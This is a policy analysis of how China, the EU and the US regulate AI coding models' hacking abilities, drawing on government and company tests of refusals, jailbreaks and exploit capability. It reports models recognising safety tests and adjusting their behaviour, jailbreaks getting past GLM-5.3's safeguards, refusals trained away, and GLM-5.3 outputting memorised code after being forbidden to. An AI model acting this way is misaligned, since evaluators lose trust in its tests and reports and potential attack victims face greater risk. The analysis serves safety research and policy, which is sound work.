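The main rules for AI services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with six other agencies. They work in four steps:

1. **Scope.** The Measures cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, including services provided through an API. They exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.
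2. **Content tests.** A provider must prevent output that Chinese law prohibits. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
3. **Filing.** A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. Regulators have applied this broadly to public chatbots.
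4. **Acting on misuse.** A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must take measures such as a warning, a restriction or an end to the service. It must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

The 31 risks include subversion, separatism, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and invasions of privacy. They do not explicitly include help with hacking, although a general entry covers other content that the law forbids. The duty to act on misuse is wider and covers hacking, because breaking into a computer is illegal. But this duty begins only when the provider discovers the activity, and the Measures set no specific standard for detecting it.

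Filings generally cover a service rather than each new model. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), updated in July 2026, lists one generative AI filing, from November 2023, and one algorithm filing, from June 2024. Moonshot has released several generations of more capable models since then. The filings show that regulators know about Kimi, but not that anyone has examined how well the latest version can write an exploit.

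The content tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently under test than in use. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports evidence of this from Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore. Neo placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so regulators anywhere would face the same problem. Neo also found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted it.

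**Real-name registration** comes from other laws. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required services that let people publish information or exchange messages to obtain users' real identities. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require AI providers to verify users by phone number, identity card or similar means before letting them publish. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, so signing up with one usually identifies the user. DeepSeek accepts sign-ups with an email address, which suggests that it does not hold foreigners to this standard.

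**The Cybersecurity Law** also requires operators of networks in China to keep logs for at least six months and assist police and state security agencies. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 mention AI for the first time. They provide for state support for AI research, better ethical rules and risk monitoring, but do not specifically require developers to test their models for hacking ability. They raise the top fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The law now also covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, not just attacks on critical infrastructure.

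**The 2021 rules on software flaws** have a more direct effect on security work. A company that supplies software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage, but do not require, independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. They forbid researchers from disclosing an unpublished flaw to any foreign person or organisation except the product's maker. If AI coding tools help Chinese companies find more flaws in their own products, the ministry will learn of more flaws, possibly before patches exist.

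The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, comes closest to addressing AI-assisted hacking. It lists cyberattacks among the risks of misuse and discusses how open models can help criminals. However, it is guidance and has no penalties.

### Which rules reach foreign users

| Rule | Foreign user of a Chinese API | Weights downloaded and run abroad |
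|---|---|---|
| 2023 Interim Measures | Outside the scope if the provider does not offer the service to the mainland public; a shared service may carry the same filters anyway | Do not apply, unless someone uses the weights to serve the mainland public |
| Real-name registration | Little sign that companies apply it | Does not apply |
| Cybersecurity Law | Covers servers and logs in China, and attacks on China from abroad | Covers attacks on China |
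| 2021 rules on flaws | Bind companies and researchers in China | Bind only users in China |
| Governance Framework 2.0 | No binding duties | No binding duties |

The Interim Measures are the hardest to apply, because companies do not always separate their domestic and foreign services. Moonshot's English terms for kimi.com are with a Singapore company, but its filing notice names the Beijing company as the site's operator. A foreigner using Kimi there may well encounter filters that Moonshot built to satisfy Chinese regulators. A separate Singapore company operates Z.ai's API for foreign customers, so Z.ai would have a stronger argument that the Measures do not cover that API.

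Downloading a model removes even this indirect protection, because China largely regulates AI services rather than model weights. A user in Brazil who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines has no Chinese provider to log the traffic or report a crime. If a company in Shanghai offers the same weights to the Chinese public, it becomes the provider and takes on those duties.

China applies a filing system, content tests and real-name rules to AI services offered to its public, and the United States has no equivalent of these. Chinese AI tools are often described as lightly regulated, which is wrong for such services. Chinese law also requires providers to act on and report any illegal use they discover, including hacking, whereas no general American law appears to require this of AI developers.

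Still, Chinese regulators have concentrated on other harms. The Next Web reports that an enforcement campaign begun in April 2026 focused on deepfakes, fraud and disinformation. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who took part in debates over the Measures, says the rules for the most capable models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang thinks those rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

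The claim is therefore much closer to the truth for a foreigner interested in hacking, who avoids most of the domestic rules. The remaining rules were designed mainly for other problems. This does not mean that US law is stricter, because American companies set the stricter controls on their tools themselves.

### CAICT's tests

China has a regular programme of safety tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, started it in April 2024 with help from an industry alliance that encourages companies to take part. ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the test results.

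In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state institute, released assessments of 15 models used for coding: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Since it rated most of the models as medium risk or worse, the institute does not appear to have been flattering the industry.

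But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a company choosing a coding tool can't tell which two of the 15 were high-risk. CAISI, by contrast, named GLM-5.2 in its findings. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it. That figure is of little use without the model's name or the starting rate, since it could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

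Other tests concern content. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering and found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content security risk.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The planned tests cover the security of coding models and AI agents, and how autonomously coding tools work. These subjects are closer to the dangers of an AI coding tool than the 31 content risks are. However, registration is voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model can choose not to have it tested.

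### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

None of the rules above appears to have required the two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights that Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Officials may have requested it informally, but there is no public sign that they did.

Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's ability to exploit flaws grew even faster than its ability to find them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Z.ai's own results on two tests. On CyberGym, where a model must find and confirm known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but well below Mythos 5 at 78%. The article concludes that Z.ai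 did not intend such a large gain in exploitation.

Z.ai planned to review GLM-5.3's safety with vetted security partners during those two weeks, but the public could already use the model. The DeepLearning.AI article lists it as available through Z.ai's API and its coding subscriptions, which start at $18 a month. This supports the report on DoNews that subscribers had access from the start.

The company also tried to give defenders a head start. On the day of the announcement, it opened a website where it reports that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and others in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source code for project maintainers. Under the 2021 rules, it can tell a foreign maker about an unpublished flaw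 in that maker's product but cannot share the details with other foreign defenders, which limits what a foreign security partner could learn before a patch came out.

Two facts weaken the case that the delay did much for safety. First, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. The GLM-5.2 weights had been public since June, so a well-funded group could have attempted similar training, though it would have needed Z.ai's methods and a lot of computing power. Second, while the full model's weights were still under review, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under an MIT licence. It had already been offering Flash anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, under the name Ox Alpha.

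On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and profits when customers prefer closed models, but Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights suggests that it shared some of the concern. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest hacking tools behind lasting identity checks, while Z.ai's restriction on the weights was temporary from the start.

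On 18 August the full weights were not yet on Hugging Face or ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. They were public by early September, so Z.ai kept roughly to its schedule. Z.ai had published the model's scores and a count of the flaws found, but it appears not to have published the safety review's tests or findings, or what it changed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the released weights are safer than the model that subscribers were using on 14 August.

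## The EU AI Act, Mistral and foreign models on the European market

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Help with cyberattacks is one of the risks they are expected to examine. Neither US federal law nor China's rules on AI services contains an equivalent duty. The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, and downloadable models as well as hosted ones. But nearly all its duties fall on the developer, who loses control of a model once people have downloaded it.

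### Which models carry which duties

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, a definition that covers every major coding model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception.

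The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. This could matter for hacking, since extra training on an existing base model can sharply improve the ability to exploit flaws, as it did for GLM-5.3.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a free licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
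| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption is therefore narrow. It removes some paperwork for less powerful models but does not cover those most useful to attackers. It also requires a free licence, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate permission for particular commercial uses. Many models described as open have such a condition.

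These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them through its AI Office began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek still has time to bring R1, released in January 2025, into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

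The Act describes the systemic-risk duties only in general terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those who don't must show compliance another way.

The Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and cyber offence. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making them easier for less skilled people or by helping skilled attackers do more damage. The Code's examples include automatically finding flaws and generating exploits, and developers now advertise both as strengths of their coding models.

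A signatory must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to publish the full report. It must also make a first incident report within two days of learning that a model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within 15 days for serious damage to property.

Open weights make several of these commitments harder to keep. For example, a developer usually can't report an incident on someone else's server because it won't hear about it. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Code also expects safeguards to withstand attempts to train them away, taking into account how the developer plans to release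 the model. If Casper and colleagues are right about retraining, no open-weight model could meet a strict reading of that requirement.

The Code's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft, ends when the developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download. A stronger open release from any country can therefore free other developers from having to secure their weaker models.

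The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Mistral's Large 4

Mistral, based in Paris, is the leading European developer of open-weight models and also sells a coding tool, Vibe Code. It released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Because Mistral is a French company that has signed the Code, the AI Office can regulate it as easily as it could any developer.

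Large 4 probably exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, though published figures do not settle it. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Over 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, the most the whole cluster could do is:

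3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

Large 4 would cross the threshold if training achieved about 20% of that maximum, and large training runs often achieve 30% or more. A second method suggests that its total could be closer to the threshold. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of text). Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens, a very large but not implausible amount of text. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report, which may give the number.

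Even below the threshold, Large 4 would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, but a business selling access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. That looks like the kind of condition the Commission's guidelines exclude. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar condition for companies with group revenue above $20 million.

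Mistral's rules for its hosted products forbid using them to compromise the security of Mistral or anyone else, including by "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities", according to ConductAtlas' *mistral ai usage policy*, which records the version dated 11 June 2026. ConductAtlas also records a ban on circumventing safety filters. The security clause makes no explicit exception for authorised testing, although a company that tests its own software is not compromising a third party. Mistral clearly expects such tests. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing of their own applications.

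Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, banned illegal activity in general but had no specific rule on hacking. It also did not apply to Mistral's open-source models, or to products running on customers' or partners' computers. If the 2026 version keeps those exclusions, the ban on malware does not cover someone who downloads Large 4 or uses it through a partner such as Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft's own terms would apply.

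**Safety tests.** Mistral spent the three weeks between the preview and the release testing Large 4 with security companies, vetted partners and unnamed state authorities, who used a version with reduced moderation. Mistral reported that the finished model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public collections. In the same comparison, the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 94%, 87% and 51% respectively. Refusal rates therefore varied more among the Chinese models than between Large 4 and either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

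This result is useful but limited. Mistral ran the test itself, apparently on the unmodified model, so the result does not show how well the refusals survive retraining. The prompts were also openly harmful, so the test does not cover hacking requests that sound legitimate. Mistral presents the model's willingness to handle those requests as an advantage. At the preview, it said that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. But these requests are dual-use, so attackers benefit from the same willingness.

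*Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mistral noticed after the preview that Large 4 might help with real attacks, though the model refused requests to attack live targets in the cases the company observed. Mistral acknowledges some danger but released the weights anyway, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. People who run the model themselves get those improvements only if they install a new version, as Cornelißen points out, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

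Stronger open models for hacking were already available when Mistral released Large 4, so the release added less to attackers' options than it otherwise would have. In Mistral's own chart of an independent cybersecurity index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Nolan (2026) nevertheless reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

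Customers of Mistral's hosted products must register an account with accurate details and a valid means of payment. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) allow the company to monitor use by automated means, and it can suspend or close accounts and report users to the authorities. Franzen reports that Mistral is also promoting options under which it keeps no customer data. These options suit a bank with confidential code, but they leave Mistral with few records to compare when monitoring for abuse.

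Mistral is also preparing a vetted tier, a separate version of Large 4 for penetration testing and simulated attacks. Approved corporate partners may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owner has explicitly consented. The security company Orange Cyberdefense has early access, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). The arrangement resembles the American programmes, except that anyone with enough hardware can download the ordinary Large 4 and try to train away its refusals. The hardware is expensive, since the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed one runs on four.

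Hosts who want to add filters have a growing number to choose from. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A responsible company could run it alongside Large 4 or a Chinese model.

### A Chinese model downloaded in Europe

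Suppose a software company in Milan downloads GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face. Under the Act, Z.ai is the provider, because it developed the model and offers it under its own name. This holds even though Z.ai is based in Beijing and the download is free, as long as Z.ai supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Z.ai could hardly deny doing so, since it sells subscriptions and API access to the same model. Hugging Face only stores the file, so it is not the provider.

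The Milan company would not become a model provider either, unless it changed the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less, so someone who publishes a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals would probably not take on the Act's duties for model providers, although criminal law might still apply.

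Z.ai may need an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that keeps its documents and answers to the AI Office, depending on the model. GLM-5.2 has an ordinary MIT licence, which exempts Z.ai from appointing a representative for it unless the model poses systemic risk. GLM-5.3's licence adds a security review for very large companies that sell access to models. That condition may disqualify GLM-5.3 from the exemption, and Z.ai would then need a representative even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

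If GLM-5.3 poses systemic risk, Z.ai has the same duties as Mistral, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code would require a safety framework, and The Next Web notes that Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. A non-signatory can show compliance by other means, so that omission is not in itself a breach, but Z.ai would have to give the AI Office evidence that it had assessed the risk.

If Z.ai ignored its duties, the AI Office could take increasingly serious steps:

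1. It could demand documents and information.
2. It could evaluate the model, if the documents were inadequate or it suspected a systemic risk. Open weights make this easy, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 showed.
3. It could require Z.ai to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission could fine Z.ai, including for refusing to answer.

The first two steps could work reasonably well against an unwilling developer, but the last two depend much more on its cooperation. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU, and withdrawing the official files would not delete existing copies or stop people from sharing them. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant to reassure businesses that fear losing a closed model, but the point applies equally when a regulator wants the model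 withdrawn.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers against a developer yet. The powers had been in force for only four months in early December 2026, and the Office can request documents without announcing it.

### Market access and its limits

The argument for the Act's reach is that foreign developers want European customers. A Chinese company that sells subscriptions, API access or support in the EU could lose income if the Commission restricts its model. A European bank that builds GLM-5.3 into a product also needs information about the model to meet its own legal duties, and may choose a competitor if Z.ai doesn't provide it. Mistral already competes on this basis by offering a service that it runs entirely in Europe under European law, and Stock has questioned whether companies can trust Chinese models.

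However, if Z.ai gave up its European sales, anyone in Europe could still download its weights from a public site or get a copy elsewhere. It would lose little direct income from those downloads, because they are free. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4, released in 2025, by withholding rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that still builds the model into a product sold there becomes responsible for the model. This gives legitimate companies a strong reason to avoid it, but an attacker sells no such product and would ignore the licence.

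The EU can therefore use market access to influence companies that want to do business there, including what they do before they publish a model, but market access gives it little influence over someone who already has the weights, whether the model's developer is in Paris or Beijing.

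## Tests of how US and Chinese models respond to requests for cyberattacks

Government institutes and private companies have tested whether coding models will help with cyberattacks. In these tests, the leading Chinese models carried out the kind of offensive work that US developers try to block on their public services. This doesn't establish that Chinese law or training is the cause, because the most detailed comparisons tested US models with filters and Chinese models without them. The Chinese models were also several months behind in capability, which limits how much their compliance helps an attacker.

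### CAISI's tests, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI's announcement does not break these figures down by topic or by US model, so they do not show how often any one model helped with hacking.

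The announcement was openly political. In it, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to come from wording alone. But the 94% figure describes a model from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to later Chinese models.

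CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, in December 2025, measured the capability and political censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but did not test whether it refused hacking requests. CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese, where its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but much less censored in English, where they agreed with 7%.

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI again tested for misuse, this time with two separate tests. For the first, it wrote 30 single-message requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and counted only the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended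 to make its answers less detailed. On this evidence, Z.ai's model was much harder to persuade to help with attacks than R1-0528 had been a year earlier.

The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

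CAISI's explanation for the difference is that GLM-5.2 refuses when the user states a malicious purpose and helps when the user does not. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in format. In the first, the model answers a single question, while in the second it has tools and a long technical task. Either the stated purpose or the format could explain why a model refuses in the first test and helps in the second, and CAISI did not vary them separately.

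Other research suggests that both matter. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) describe testing thirteen coding models on their own unpublished benchmark. The models nearly always refused to explain a harmful topic in words, but they refused less often when asked to write the matching harmful program. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

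*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four older models by having each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. Erdem presented the job as an authorised security test. Three of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini) and one was Chinese, a small self-hosted version of Qwen. No model sustained a refusal in any of the 400 runs. Gemini broke into all three services on the server in 85 runs, Claude in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen in 25. In this test, the developer's country made no visible difference to the models' willingness to attack, but it is impossible to say how much the framing contributed because Erdem ran no comparison without it.

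The next Chinese model CAISI tested was Kimi K3, this time jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The assessment gives no refusal rate and is mostly about how well the model performed.

The main exercise was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself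 once someone gives it access. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers guaranteed a route through it.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. So in July 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models would attempt an attack on hardened browser software but could not finish the hardest part.

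### Tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, narrowed that gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the gain Z.ai reported on ExploitBench.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12%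 of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells a competing product and has argued for restricting models of this kind. Its refusal test also compared a Chinese model run without filters to an American one run with them. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because GLM-5.3's weights are public and anyone can repeat the work. It is also compatible with Mistral's test, in which GLM-5.3 refused 87% of openly malicious requests, because Mistral tested plain requests while Anthropic tested attempts to get round the refusals.

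The security company Irregular tested the official weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 full attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it used its foothold in one application to reach internal services, then worked across several machines and wrote its own tools to extract the target data. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. Its earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that the self-hosted GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks.

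Three of 13 is still far below the best US result. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

Irregular also found that memorised code may inflate capability scores. In separate tests, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it notice what had changed. When Irregular forbade it to output memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answer. An attacker studying a company's private software would not get that help. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the scores on both sides of the comparison may be inflated.

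### The capability gap

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding when the best closed models first matched an open-weight model's score. The estimates below come from UK AISI, CAISI and the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains its method in the most detail. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate the gap for GLM-5.3.

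| Tester and type of test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 70 separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 separate tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
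| CAISI, September assessment | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

All the open-weight models in the table are Chinese and all the closed ones are American, so the gap between countries is also the gap between open and closed models. AISI describes it as one between open and closed models. In its internal tests, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

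GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the long network attack, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan, and it gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also warns that its estimate of the gap does not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much more capable than earlier models. Anthropic's figures of 12% and 14% suggest that GLM-5.3 came close on one measure within about four months.

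UK AISI's results also bear on whether attackers choose Chinese models for their price. The institute compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

- Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.
- Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

In the second comparison, the Chinese model did the same work for about a forty-fifth of the price. The institute used the developers' advertised prices and compared each Chinese model with an older US model of similar ability, so a newer, cheaper US model might narrow the gap. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. But in mid-2026 the price difference gave someone with many targets a strong reason to choose DeepSeek, even if every model had the same safeguards.

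### Nationality or open weights

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the US models' filters on for the refusal tests. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The Chinese models had no added filters in either set of tests.

Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the two sets of US results describe different products. If Opus 4.8's filters block a task, an ordinary customer cannot use the model at the level of ability that CAISI recorded. Comparing capability scores alone therefore overstates the advantage an attacker would gain from a US model.

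The refusal test also varies both the developer's country and whether a host filters the traffic. Two further tests would separate their effects. One would send the same requests to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service, with whatever filters it has. The other would run gpt-oss-120b from its weights alongside GLM-5.3, so that neither model had filters. CAISI's 2025 comparison included gpt-oss, but its announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the US models.

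The Kimi K3 assessment may be a partial exception. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and say that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. This suggests they probably used a hosted version, but they do not describe its filters, so the result does not establish how Moonshot's own service treats such requests.

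Mistral's test at least compared open-weight models with each other. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had refusal rates 43 percentage points apart, so nationality is a poor predictor of refusals in that group. AISI found similar variation in its tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro refused tasks occasionally but not consistently. Overall, safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of open models.

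Research on political refusals supports the same caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. The overall difference in political refusals between countries depended on which models the researchers compared. The patterns were much clearer when they kept the model the same and changed only one detail of the request. Chinese models refused far more often when a political activity took place in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

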